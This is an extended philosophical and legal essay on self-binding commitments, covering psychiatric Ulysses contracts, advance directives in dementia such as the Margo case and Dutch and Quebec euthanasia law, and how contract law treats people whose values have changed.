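Franklin-Hall treats the person who makes a Ulysses contract and the person it binds as one person with one set of values. In *The Just Soul*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks that a single person can contain parties with claims against each other. He compares two ways of getting an early start on a road trip. One is to stop a friend, Doug, from drinking by pouring away his beer, slipping him a sleeping pill and locking him in his room. The other is to do the same to oneself. Most people think it is wrong to do this to Doug but not to oneself.

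Sebo tests this by gradually merging the two. A scientist puts a poet who loves early mornings and a punk musician who lives at night into one body, with twelve hours each. At first neither remembers what the other does. Then the scientist gives them a shared chain of memories. Sebo argues that at each step it would still be wrong for the musician to win by threats or by covering their shared face with tattoos. They disagree about how to live and have to live together, which is enough to put them in the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make fair rules possible and necessary. He concludes that an ordinary person's day self and night self can be in the same position, even though they are one person by any standard theory, and that each then has a duty, other things being equal, not to coerce the other.

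He softens this by letting them bind each other far more often than friends may, because they share so much more. If four hours' sleep is a fair compromise, the poet may insist that the musician go to bed by two, and in extreme cases may put a sleeping pill in his food.

Nora's manic episodes probably do not amount to a party in this sense. The punk musician has friends, a career and settled tastes, whereas a few weeks of mania may bring nothing that lasts from one episode to the next. Sebo's idea still suggests a better way to write her contract. If only the wishes Nora has when she is well count, she may ask for admission at the first sign of excitement. A fairer contract would leave her alone when she is merely sleepless and full of plans, and would have her admitted when she tries to spend the savings.

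Ana at 50 has aims of her own, but she and her younger self cannot agree on rules, because the younger woman can set up the trustee and the older one can never answer her. When one side holds all the power, fairness seems to require it to use less of it, for instance by giving the trustee an end date.

### How a self-binding directive works

Psychiatry has gone furthest in putting Ulysses contracts into practice. A self-binding directive lets a patient consent in advance to compulsory admission and treatment. Its main attraction is that treatment can start earlier. The ethicist Matthé Scholten points out in a statement from Ruhr University Bochum (2023) that the legal threshold for compulsion is high, usually a risk of significant harm to health, and that people in a manic episode often do themselves social and financial damage well before they reach it. One Dutch patient told researchers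 that she never becomes dangerous enough to be admitted without a directive.

The process has five steps:

1. **Drafting.** While well, the patient and her clinician write down the warning signs, the treatment she wants and does not want, and how long it may last.
2. **Trigger.** Someone close to her, or a clinician, notices the signs.
3. **Assessment.** Professionals check that the signs are the ones she described and, under most proposals, that she has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. A judge may have to approve.
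4. **Treatment.** The hospital admits and treats her over her objections, within the limits she set.
5. **Review.** After she recovers, she and the clinicians go over what happened and revise the directive.

The Netherlands passed a law on Ulysses contracts that took effect in 2008, and replaced it in 2020 with the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act. According to the Dutch government's text of the Act, a person of 16 or over who can reasonably assess her own interests may make a declaration binding herself in advance to compulsory care. She and her clinician must state the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the kind of care and its maximum duration, when it has to end, how long the declaration is valid, and which relatives to contact. An independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that she is competent. She, the clinician and the hospital's medical director all sign, and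 the director sends a copy to the public prosecutor.

She can change or withdraw the declaration at any time, but only by the same procedure, including the certificate of competence. Nora therefore couldn't cancel hers during a manic episode, but she could a month later. Under this rule Ana could also end her arrangement with the trustee if a doctor confirmed that she was of sound mind. The Dutch law prevents people from cancelling a declaration because of illness, but still lets them cancel it if their values change.

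Activating a directive is slow. A psychiatrist who has not treated the patient for at least a year has to examine her, and the prosecutor may take up to four weeks to decide whether to ask a judge for an order. Scholten and colleagues say the whole procedure can take even longer, while a crisis may develop in days. Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012), in *Choosing to limit choice*, had already warned under the earlier law that too many detailed rules would undermine the power that directives were meant to give patients. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, a comparison of policy in three countries, notes that Dutch patients can also refuse treatment in advance, but doctors may override a refusal of psychiatric treatment when the patient meets the criteria for compulsion. An advance request for compulsory treatment therefore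 carries more weight than an advance refusal of it.

German law takes nearly the opposite approach. Doctors must follow a patient's advance refusal of treatment, but she cannot authorise compulsory treatment in advance under conditions she sets herself.

England and Wales have chosen something weaker than the Dutch directive. The Mental Health Act 2025 received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025 (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Mental Health Act 2025*). Section 44 introduces the advance choice document, a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about admission, detention or treatment, for a time when she lacks capacity. Health bodies will have to provide information about these documents, arrange help with writing them, and take into account that the year after leaving hospital is a particularly good time to write one. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health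 Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) lists advance choice documents among the Act's reforms.

Nora could use such a document to ask for early admission. But Section 44 gives doctors no new power to detain her at her request, and it applies only once she has lost capacity. The section did not take effect immediately. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, expects the government to introduce the Act in stages over about a decade, with the first significant phase in 2028.

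### What people with bipolar disorder think of it

In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire about advance planning to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the answers of 932 people who reported a clinical diagnosis. When asked whether it was a good idea to state that others should respect one's care plan even if one no longer agreed with it when ill, 77 per cent said definitely or probably yes, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent said no.

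The researchers then studied the reasons given by 565 respondents who explained their answers clearly. Of these, 82 per cent were in favour. The figure is higher partly because neutral respondents were much less likely to give a reason.

Among the supporters, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite switch rather than a gradual slide. Several said they became a different person, and gave this as a reason to overrule that person. This suggests that they meant losing themselves for a while, as Delaere's argument requires, although a philosopher might take the phrase as a reason against overruling. Others spoke of suicide, and of plans that felt like their true desires until the episode ended. Some saw the directive as a way of keeping control. One, who gives staff permission to detain her, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

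Half of the opponents raised practical difficulties, such as a plan that had gone out of date, and two in five objected on principle that what they want when ill is also valid. One opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic, found those periods productive, and feared that a psychiatrist would press for treatment that she did not want. Franklin-Hall's criterion could favour the later refusal in her case.

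The survey has several limitations. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list responded, counting carers, and most respondents were well-educated white British women. The question began by saying that "some people think" such a statement is a good idea, and it did not mention force or detention, so some who agreed may have pictured something milder than compulsory admission. However, a third of respondents had experienced compulsion themselves, including 36 per cent of the supporters and 25 per cent of the opponents, though the people most embittered by detention may not have stayed on a charity's mailing list.

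Later studies have used interviews. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with patients, relatives, professionals and researchers in Germany, where such directives have no legal force. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people, including seven patients, who had experience of enforceable directives in the Netherlands.

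The Dutch interviews show where the five steps break down. One patient had written that a little excitement was acceptable, then found it hard to tell where ordinary high spirits ended. Another patient's sister rang the clinic to say that things were going wrong. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within weeks the sister proved right. A woman who had asked for medication immediately on admission waited a week for it because the outpatient team had not told the ward about her directive. One nurse practitioner said that everyone, including the court, agreed that a case was urgent, but the order did not arrive within the three days it should have taken. Van Melle and colleagues favour a special procedure in which a relative and the psychiatrist apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

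### Coercion, disputed capacity and disability rights

Critics fear that directives will lead to more coercion, because doctors will use them too soon. Some of the Dutch interviewees reported the reverse. Reminding patients of what they had written sometimes persuaded them to accept treatment voluntarily, and one psychologist thought that early medication could halve the time a particular patient spent in hospital. These are the impressions of people who had chosen to write or support directives, in a country where very few patients have one. Scholten and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatric advance directives in general reduce involuntary admissions, but that may not hold for directives written to permit them. There is little measurement of what self-binding directives do. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 articles of reasons for and against them in *Self-binding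 directives in psychiatric practice*, and King's College London's account of the review calls for pilot projects.

The sharper dispute is about capacity. A directive is useful because it lets others intervene early, but early in an episode the patient may still be competent to refuse. If doctors wait until she clearly is not, her savings may be gone. Gergel and colleagues are somewhat reassured that only six of the sceptical or neutral respondents mentioned premature use, and that most described their loss of judgement as unmistakable. But people can be sure afterwards about a moment that nobody could identify at the time, as the dispute between the sister and the clinic shows. King's College London's account favours "capacity-sensitive" directives, with independent review and proper assessment of capacity. Franklin-Hall's criterion would in principle permit earlier action, since a competent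 refusal can still be a poor expression of what someone values. But it would be a dangerous rule for a duty doctor at night, because almost any refusal can look that way to someone who disagrees with it.

Disability rights advocates have a more basic objection. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and calls for an end to capacity assessment and involuntary treatment. It also supports everyone's right to plan in advance. Gergel and colleagues argue that their respondents' answers show these positions are in tension, since many people want to use that right to request involuntary treatment.

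That reply has force because nobody has to sign a directive, so those who reject the idea can stay out of it. A majority in favour would not justify compelling the person who values her manic periods. But people can stay out only if signing is really voluntary, and Scholten and colleagues report that people in all three countries worried about pressure from relatives or professionals. One British respondent said that her family was very controlling and that she found the thought of committing herself for ever daunting.

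Dutch rules require every declaration to have an expiry date, so Nora would not be bound for ever. If she signs at 30 and by 45 has decided, while well, that she can live with her manic periods, she can cancel the declaration or let it run out. But if she never gets round to cancelling it and falls ill while it is still valid, the hospital could enforce a wish she gave up years before. Regular renewal makes this less likely, but it depends on long periods of health in which to reconsider, which people with bipolar disorder usually have and people with advanced dementia do not.

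## Advance directives after dementia

A woman with advancing dementia may have written instructions about her care while she was competent but now seem to want something different. Other people then have to decide which wish to follow.

Philosophers often discuss this problem through the case of Margo, a patient with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, visited and described in 1991. She carried mystery novels but turned the pages at random, painted nearly the same picture again and again, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, with a clear mind, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. If she now catches pneumonia, her doctors must choose between giving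 her antibiotics, which would probably cure her, and letting her die as she asked.

Unlike Ana, Margo no longer understands her old convictions and does not know that she signed anything.

### Dworkin's case for following the directive

Dworkin thought that the doctors should let Margo die, partly for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that he distinguished experiential interests from critical ones. People have an experiential interest in enjoyable experiences and in avoiding unpleasant ones. That interest ends when the enjoyment does, so giving a grown woman the dolls she loved as a child does her no good. People have a critical interest in what they value coming about, whether or not they ever feel the benefit. A sailor who cares about his wooden boat has such an interest, so it makes sense to look after the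 boat for his sake even after he dies. If Margo used to think that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, keeping her alive harms her critical interests, however pleasant her days are.

Dworkin also argues from autonomy. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks why anyone should respect a decision that is bad for the person who makes it. His answer, which he calls the integrity view, is that autonomy matters because it allows people to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejects a common alternative, the evidentiary view, on which people's decisions deserve respect because they generally know their own interests better than others do. Many smokers, he points out, believe that smoking is against their interests, and they still have a right to smoke. On the evidentiary view, Margo's directive would count for little, because she wrote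 it about circumstances she had never experienced.

On the integrity view, a patient has a right to autonomy only if she can still direct her life as a whole by some coherent set of values. This ability is more general than the competence to make a particular decision. Someone who can no longer run his business may still fully understand a choice between staying at home and moving to an institution. Dworkin thinks that people with serious dementia have lost the general ability, so their present choices have no authority of their own, though others must still act in their interests. Their earlier competent decisions keep their authority, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

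Dworkin defends this view with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. Suppose he does beg for one after an accident. If his mind is clear, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will regret it the next day. But if the accident has deranged him and he will regret the transfusion once he recovers his senses, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy. The difference is that only the clear-headed man is competent to revoke his earlier refusal. So Dworkin would enforce a directive against someone who has lost capacity, but not a Ulysses contract against someone who still has it.

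The inference from the Witness's case to Margo's is open to doubt, because the deranged Witness may still have his faith as a sleeping man does, whereas Margo has permanently lost her convictions. Eric Vogelstein argues in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* that respect for autonomy requires others to honour only desires still attributable to the person. This test, which is close to the one Franklin-Hall proposed for Ulysses contracts, would protect the Witness's directive but probably not Margo's.

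Dworkin accepts that his argument has "austere consequences". On his view, if a patient with dementia once refused treatment and now pleads to live, respect for his autonomy requires doctors to withhold the treatment. Dworkin allows that they may be unable to do this, or may have other good reasons to treat him, but insists that these reasons compete with the patient's autonomy. His argument covers only people who actually made a decision about the situation they are now in. A family cannot claim precedent autonomy for a father merely because he used to be energetic and would probably have hated being confined to bed. Most people with dementia made no such decision, so precedent autonomy has no bearing on their care.

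### What Margo's present life counts for

The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has opposed Dworkin's view since the 1980s. She points out that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Margo can, so on this view she should be given the antibiotics. Concern for present welfare can also favour stopping treatment, as it would if Margo had asked her doctors to keep her alive no matter what but now spent her days in terror and fought every drip.

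Dresser argues that Margo did not know, when she signed, how good her life with dementia would be. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that it is paternalistic to set Margo's aside for this reason. People do make most decisions this way, but they can usually correct them. A man who emigrates and hates the new country can go home, whereas Margo cannot compare her life with what she expected and revoke the directive. The reply would be stronger if Margo had nursed her own mother through dementia and knew what she was refusing.

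More recently, Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, argues that the weaknesses of advance decision-making and the duty to safeguard people living with disabilities justify limits on how a directive can affect Margo's care. A contented patient who had signed no directive would get the antibiotics without argument.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's claim that demented patients can no longer generate critical interests. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can destroy short-term memory, and with it the ability to act on values, long before it destroys the ability to value. A woman in the middle stages may no longer care about her independence but still care deeply about her family, though she can't remember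 how to telephone them. Jaworska thinks that the woman's surviving values should govern her care, and that whoever decides on her behalf should help her act on them.

Whether Jaworska's argument protects Margo from her directive depends on the stage of her illness. If she is upset at having missed her grandson's birthday, she plainly still values something, and the argument protects her. It is harder to say whether she values painting or merely enjoys it, so in that case she may fall below the threshold and the directive would apply again.

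Seana Shiffrin sets a lower threshold for protecting a patient's current choices. She thinks that an important part of autonomy is being able to control one's own experience by making choices, and that this ability deserves protection as long as someone has a will to exercise. A follower of Dworkin can answer that a mere preference matters much less than a choice that expresses someone's values, but a preference may still matter enough to rule out force. If Margo had asked in advance for euthanasia and now pulled her arm away from the needle, her doctor would have to hold her down to carry out the request. Her earlier refusal of antibiotics is different, because doctors can comply with it without touching her.

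### The identity objection

Dworkin assumes throughout that Margo is the woman who signed the directive. He admits that many of his conclusions would have to go if identity did not survive dementia. The identity objection runs as follows:

1. A directive has authority over a patient's treatment because a competent person may decide what happens to herself.
2. The patient is the person who signed only if enough psychological connection or continuity joins the two.
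3. In severe dementia, too little remains.
4. So the patient is somebody else, and the signer had no authority to decide how doctors should treat her.

In *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, Dowie (2024) compares such a directive to a decision about a neighbour who has Alzheimer's disease. By the same reasoning, letting the patient die might amount to homicide.

The third premise is open to doubt. On Parfit's account, identity needs only an unbroken chain of links. Alzheimer's disease usually takes years, and Margo today has nearly all the habits, likes and abilities that she had yesterday, even if she has forgotten yesterday. So the chain may never have broken, although she has very little in common with the woman who signed. The objection fits sudden changes better. Dowie imagines a man whose brain injury leaves him without his old memories or personality but able to make some basic decisions.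 If someone like that is a new person, he can speak for himself and nobody needs the old directive.

A weaker objection allows that Margo may be the same person as the signer, but holds that so little connects the two that the signer's wishes have lost most of their authority over her. This is Parfit's argument about promises again, and some answers to the identity objection do not address it.

### Answers that keep Margo and the signer together

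The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote a standard work on deciding for incompetent patients, answer the objection by setting a low threshold for survival. If a little psychological continuity is enough, a patient remains the person who signed until she has lost almost all of it. By then she is no longer a person, so the directive never lets one person rule another. For patients past that point, they say the signer has "something like a property right" over what happens to the being she leaves behind, much as people have a say over their own corpses.

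The low threshold is plausible for Margo, who by this measure still has much of her old self. But the comparison with corpses fails when the patient resists, because a corpse cannot be frightened. Nobody thinks that owning a dog entitles people to do whatever they like to it when it struggles. Buchanan suggested in an earlier paper that a directive's moral force declines along with continuity. Dowie objects that the directive would then lose its force just as the patient developed the condition it was written for.

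David DeGrazia rejects the second premise instead. He argues that each of us is fundamentally a living human organism, and that an organism is a person for part of its life, just as it may be a child or an adolescent for part of it. Margo is the same organism as the signer, so she is the same individual, however little she remembers. On this view, the directive does not govern someone else, but it does not follow that Margo's earlier wish should prevail over her present one. Ana at 25 and Ana at 50 are also one organism, and the younger Ana's wishes do not automatically take priority.

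DeGrazia adds that a competent person has more reason to care about her later, demented self if she sees that stage as part of her own life story. Jaworska objects in her encyclopedia entry that nobody can choose to have this kind of concern, any more than a man can come to have it for a stranger by writing the stranger into his autobiography. DeGrazia's view also raises a problem for directives, because people who refuse treatment in advance often say that with dementia "it wouldn't be me any more". If identifying with the later patient strengthens the signer's stake in her, these signers have weakened theirs.

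In *Precedent autonomy and personal identity* (1999), the philosopher Michael Quante argues that the objection confuses persistence with biographical identity, a distinction much like the one Schechtman drew between the amnesiac's question and the adolescent's. Margo's illness has badly damaged her biographical identity, but it doesn't follow that she has failed to persist. Since she persists, Quante sees directives as an acceptable way for people to extend their autonomy into a time when they can't exercise it. He reaches the same conclusion about Ulysses contracts.

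His distinction is a good reply to anyone who would reject every directive because the patient is "not the same woman", but it rules out only that blanket objection. A doctor could accept everything Quante says about identity and still hesitate if Margo reached for the pills, because even if directives are acceptable in general, following one can be wrong on a particular day.

A different approach is to accept that Margo may be somebody else and ask what the signer would owe her. Jecker, in *Advance Care Planning*, proposes that prior wishes sometimes bind because of a special relationship between the earlier person and the later one. The legal scholar Alasdair Maclean, whose view Dowie discusses, compares it to the relationship between a parent and a child. Parents may make medical decisions for their children but may not refuse treatment that a child clearly needs. By that standard, the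 signer could choose Margo's nursing home and doctor but could not deny her a cure for pneumonia while she was enjoying life. Maclean says it may be better to err on the side of keeping the patient alive.

Dowie replies that the law does not treat adults without capacity as children, and that someone acting for such an adult should do what she would have wanted. This is a fair description of many legal systems, but it assumes too much as an argument against Maclean, who asks why the wishes of a woman who may no longer exist should settle the matter.

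### Weighing the two lives

Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual lives on through Alzheimer's disease, so he can set the identity objection aside, but his view still raises a problem for directives. Parfit held that people may care less about their future as their psychological ties to it weaken, and McMahan thinks they should. On his view, the strength of someone's present interest in a future event depends on how good or bad the event will be and how closely she is now tied to the self who will live through it. McMahan calls interests measured this way time-relative interests.

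His example is a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work and has just developed Alzheimer's disease. She thinks that living on with dementia would be degrading and worse than death, but that her life is worth living while she remains competent. A directive she can trust allows her to live through the good years. Without one, she might feel she had to kill herself too soon.

McMahan would follow the directive. He describes the earlier self as the higher, rational and autonomous self, whose interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the patient's life. He also thinks that severe dementia leaves her with only a weak interest in continuing to live, because so little ties her to her own future.

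Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, objects that McMahan cannot apply this discount to one side only. Suppose, with invented figures, that the earlier woman's interest in avoiding life with dementia has an undiscounted weight of 100, and the patient's interest in two more years of pleasant life has an undiscounted weight of 50. If the patient's tie to those two years is 0.3, her interest falls to 15, far below 100, and the directive should be followed. But if the earlier woman's tie to the patient is 0.1 and her interest is discounted too, it falls to 10, which is less than the patient's 15, and the patient should live.

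McMahan could answer that the woman's interest is in the shape of her life, not in what the patient will feel, so there is nothing to discount. She may well see it that way. But this makes her claim on the doctors harder to accept, because they would be letting a contented patient die to improve the shape of a life that, on McMahan's account, has little to do with that patient.

Jaworska weighs the two sides differently. She grants that the earlier woman has a serious interest in keeping her life story intact, but thinks that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. She considers the patient's interest in survival more vital, and the patient has that interest now. Jaworska's judgement seems the better one about Margo, but it is less persuasive about a patient who is neither happy nor clearly suffering and no longer shows any sign of wanting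 to go on living.

### Directives as contracts

Dowie accepts Parfit's account of identity for the sake of argument and looks for a basis for directives that doesn't depend on psychological continuity. Dowie first argues that if psychological discontinuity made a directive void, hardly anyone could refuse treatment in advance, because people nearly always lose consciousness and suffer brain damage before they die. The same reasoning would imply that someone who shot himself had killed somebody else.

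The argument about suicide does not work. A man who shoots himself ends his own psychological life, and nobody has to survive his own death to have died. An unconscious patient also differs from Margo, because he has no new wishes to set against his old ones, and the identity objection concerns patients who are conscious and still want things.

Dowie's positive proposal does not depend on this argument. It relies on the legal and social practice of treating a human being as one individual throughout life, a practice that also counts against Ana. Dowie suggests that a directive then works rather like a contract with the health service. The doctor offers care, the patient accepts it on certain terms, and a doctor who treats her against those terms has broken the agreement and may have committed an assault. People commonly make contracts while alive and well that others carry out once the maker's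 mind has gone. Examples are life insurance and will contracts, such as an agreement to leave a college money for a scholarship in return for naming it after the donor.

When a person's earlier and later selves conflict, Dowie gives priority to the most recent self who had enough capacity to decide. So the man with the brain injury can overrule his old directive, because he can still make simple choices. Margo cannot overrule hers if she has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Her reaching for the pills would matter only if it showed that she had more capacity than the doctors thought.

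The contractual account explains well why a doctor owes it to the signer to do as she asked. It has more trouble explaining why the patient should bear the loss. When an insurance company pays out or a college receives its bequest, the person who made the contract is dead and loses nothing, but Margo is alive and loses two pleasant years. If she is a different individual from the signer, as Dowie's starting point allows, then two other people have made a contract that imposes a loss on her, which ordinary contracts cannot do. Dowie has to answer that she counts as the same person socially and legally. But the practice of treating her as one individual also gives her the ordinary protections of a patient, so it can't by itself show that her old signature outweighs them.

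### The Dutch case and Quebec's law

Legal systems have had to decide cases in which a patient had asked for euthanasia in advance, which are harder than Margo's. Dutch law has allowed a doctor to act on such a written request since 2002. In April 2016 a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. After her diagnosis in 2012 she had written that she wanted euthanasia and did not want to end up in a home for people with dementia. In a later version she had written that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she often said that she wanted to die, but also that things were not yet bad enough. The doctor concluded that she could no longer understand the question, and put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When the woman moved to get up during the procedure, her relatives held her while the doctor finished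 the injection.

A regional review committee found that the doctor had not acted with due care, partly because the wording was unclear. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case against a doctor under the 2002 law. A court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019, and in April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands left the acquittal in place. It held that a doctor may follow an earlier written request from someone whose advanced dementia has left her unable to express her will. The request must specifically cover that situation, the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor must meet the law's other requirements. If the wording is ambiguous, the doctor may interpret it in light of what the patient meant.

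Under the Supreme Court's ruling, the doctor may not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that her actual condition is not the one she foresaw in her request. Her present behaviour is therefore evidence about whether the request applies, but she has no power to cancel the request. Later in 2020 the Dutch review committees revised their guidance accordingly. A doctor need not agree a time with a patient who cannot understand the conversation, and may sedate her beforehand if there are signs that she will become agitated. The practice is rare, and only six of the 427 cases of euthanasia for dementia that the committees counted for 2024 involved an advanced stage of the disease.

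Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024. Someone with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity can make a request while she is still competent. A doctor or specialist nurse helps her describe the symptoms that should trigger the aid. To receive it, she must later show those symptoms repeatedly and appear to be suffering unbearably. Canada's Criminal Code did not provide for such requests when the Quebec law took effect, so the province told its prosecutors not to pursue doctors who followed its rules.

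Quebec gives more weight to resistance than the Netherlands. Professionals must respect any refusal the patient shows, even though she no longer has the capacity to withdraw her request. But they have to distinguish a refusal from a symptom of the illness, and many people with advanced dementia push away anyone who tries to wash or dress them. Federal Canadian law draws a similar line in the narrower case of a dying patient who has agreed to a date and loses capacity before it. Her earlier consent no longer counts if she resists by words, sounds or gestures, but an involuntary reaction to being touched is not resistance.

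Margo would not qualify for euthanasia in the Netherlands or Quebec, because both require suffering and she is happy. Doctors deciding on euthanasia there therefore avoid the conflict that Dworkin and Dresser argue about, between an earlier wish to die and a life that is going well. The conflict still arises over treating her pneumonia, because a person who refused antibiotics in advance does not have to be suffering for the refusal to apply.

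## How the law releases people from what they once agreed to

A court would probably not make Ana pay, because in common-law countries such as England and the United States a promise to make a gift is usually not a contract, and Ben gave her nothing in return. Her loss of faith would not matter. At most, an American court might compensate Ben for the roof loan he took out because he was counting on her. To see how the law treats someone whose values have changed, suppose instead that at 25 Ana promised the payments in exchange for Ben's half of their parents' house, and has lived there ever since.

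As Matsumura explains, judges interpret a contract by what both parties intended when they signed it, and a party who later wants something else must still perform or pay. E. Allan Farnsworth, who wrote *Changing Your Mind* (1998) about how the law handles regretted decisions, thought the idea that a person may evolve into a "later self" had made "no significant impact on the courts". According to *Law and Regret*, a review of the book, Farnsworth found six principles behind the rules on regret: reliance, intention, dependence, public interest, anti-speculation and repose. Only reliance and intention matter much to his argument, and both favour Ben, who gave up half a house because of a promise that Ana meant.

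The law releases people from agreements for many reasons. Sometimes circumstances have changed, sometimes the agreement concerns a freedom that nobody may sign away, and occasionally judges talk as if the person has changed.

### Paying instead of performing

If a seller backs out of a contract to deliver ordinary office chairs, a common-law court will normally let her keep the chairs but make her compensate the buyer for his loss. This payment is called expectation damages because it is meant to put the buyer where he would have been if she had kept the contract. A court can also order someone to do what they promised, which is called specific performance. Common-law judges mostly reserve it for land and unique goods, but it is the normal remedy in civil-law systems such as those of France and Germany.

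Dagan and Heller (2023), in *Specific Performance*, defend the common-law rule that courts usually award money for a broken contract instead of ordering performance. They see the rule as protecting the promisor's future self. A contract lets someone recruit other people to her plans by committing her later self in return, and they think this is justified only so far as the present self's control over the later one is justified. Most buyers can carry on with their plans if they get money, so making the later self perform would take more from her than the buyer needs. The exception is someone buying a particular home to live in, because money may not replace it.

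The seller can pay damages instead of performing, whether she has had a religious conversion or found a better price. This freedom does little for Ana, because what she promised was money. A court could order her to pay what she owed, and Dagan and Heller think such an order affects a later self much less than an order to perform would. That seems right for most debts, but Ana objects to where the money goes. She might feel less compromised if the court told her to pay Ben and left him to pass it on.

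Bagchi argues that contract law is, and should be, more lenient about changes of mind than the morality of promising would suggest. For example, the law usually lets people pay damages instead of doing what they agreed to do, but a friend who promised to come to a wedding and sent a cheque for the cost of her dinner would still have broken her word.

### When the world changes

In 1902 a man hired rooms in London to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII. The king fell ill, the procession did not take place on the agreed days, and English judges decided that the man did not have to pay the rest of the rent. Lawyers call this frustration of purpose. The related doctrine of impracticability covers events that interfere with performance itself, such as the death of a key person or the destruction of something the contract depends on. Neither doctrine normally helps if the parties could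 have foreseen the event. When one of them applies, the promisor owes no damages, although a court may order her to return money already received.

Ana could say that her purpose has gone too, since she was paying in order to serve God. But nobody could have watched the procession from those rooms, whereas the school still teaches the religion she signed up to support.

The legal scholar Anthony Kronman thought the law should sometimes take account of a change like Ana's. Matsumura treats Kronman's 1983 article "Paternalism and the Law of Contracts" as the main source for the argument that a changed self deserves protection. Kronman distinguished disappointment from regret. A farmer who agrees to sell his wheat at a fixed price just before the price doubles is disappointed, but he can still see that the deal was sensible given what he knew. Regret, in Kronman's sense, comes from a change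 of goals, and his example is a religious conversion. The person who made the contract may now find it pointless or even reprehensible, though every fact she relied on has turned out to be true.

### Work that nobody can be made to do

Suppose Ana had signed a contract at 25 to teach at the school for thirty years. No common-law court would order her to return at 50, though she might owe damages for leaving. Kronman's distinction is meant to explain this rule. If a court made her teach, she would spend every day acting on goals she had given up, and she might lose confidence in her ability to make lasting commitments. Paying damages might hurt too, but it would not remind her of her former self every day.

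This describes Ana well, but the rule also protects people whose goals have not changed. The opera singer Johanna Wagner, for example, agreed to sing only at one London theatre and then accepted more money from another. In 1852 an English judge would not order her to sing for the first theatre, although he forbade her to sing for its rival. Matsumura notes that it is unclear whether Kronman's theory covers someone who has merely had a better offer. If it does not, it explains only part of the rule.

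Dagan and Heller's position is easier to defend here because it does not depend on how the promisor has changed. They think that ordering someone to provide personal services threatens her control over her own life so much that no contract should allow it, even if she could foresee her future perfectly. They do not extend this protection to employers, and would let courts more often order an employer to keep an employee on as promised. They regard agreements not to work for a competitor as a hard case, since these also restrict what a later self can do for a living.

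California also bars anyone from enforcing a contract for personal services against an employee for more than seven years from the start of the work. The actress Olivia de Havilland relied on this limit after Warner Bros. suspended her for refusing parts and added the suspensions to the end of her contract. An appeals court ruled in 1944 that seven years meant seven calendar years. An employee who leaves after that time owes no damages for the remaining years of the contract. Record companies later obtained an exception that lets them claim damages for albums a musician promised but did not deliver.

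People change a good deal in seven years, but the seven-year limit makes more sense as a cap on how much of a working life one contract can commit than as a rule about changed selves. The actress need not show that she has changed, and a 60-year-old who has hardly changed since 53 gets the same release as a 27-year-old who has changed greatly since 20. As early as 1856, Massachusetts judges refused to enforce a contract for an unlimited period of servitude.

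The US Congress also banned peonage in 1867. Peonage means forcing someone to work off a debt, and the ban applies even if the worker agreed to the arrangement. In 1905 the Supreme Court explained that a debtor may agree to repay a loan by working, but can stop at any time, and the lender can then sue only for damages. The worker has this freedom even if the only thing she has changed her mind about is the job.

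### Cooling off, starting again and running out of time

American buyers have three business days to cancel most purchases above a small sum from a door-to-door seller, and shoppers in the European Union have fourteen days to cancel most online purchases. The buyer returns the goods, the seller refunds the money, and neither pays damages. These rules are for people who signed under pressure or without seeing what they were buying. Few people's values change in that time, so a cooling-off period is more like a friend taking away a smoker's cigarettes than a release for Ana.

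Childbirth more plausibly changes the person. Under Massachusetts law, a mother cannot agree to give up her baby for adoption until the fourth day after the birth, whatever she said before. Some legal scholars have defended similar protection for surrogate mothers, arguing that pregnancy can change a woman's identity. One of them, Jennifer Brown, concluded that the woman who was not yet pregnant cannot bind the mother. But the Massachusetts rule also makes sense if the mother is still the same person, because once she has held her baby she knows what she would be giving up.

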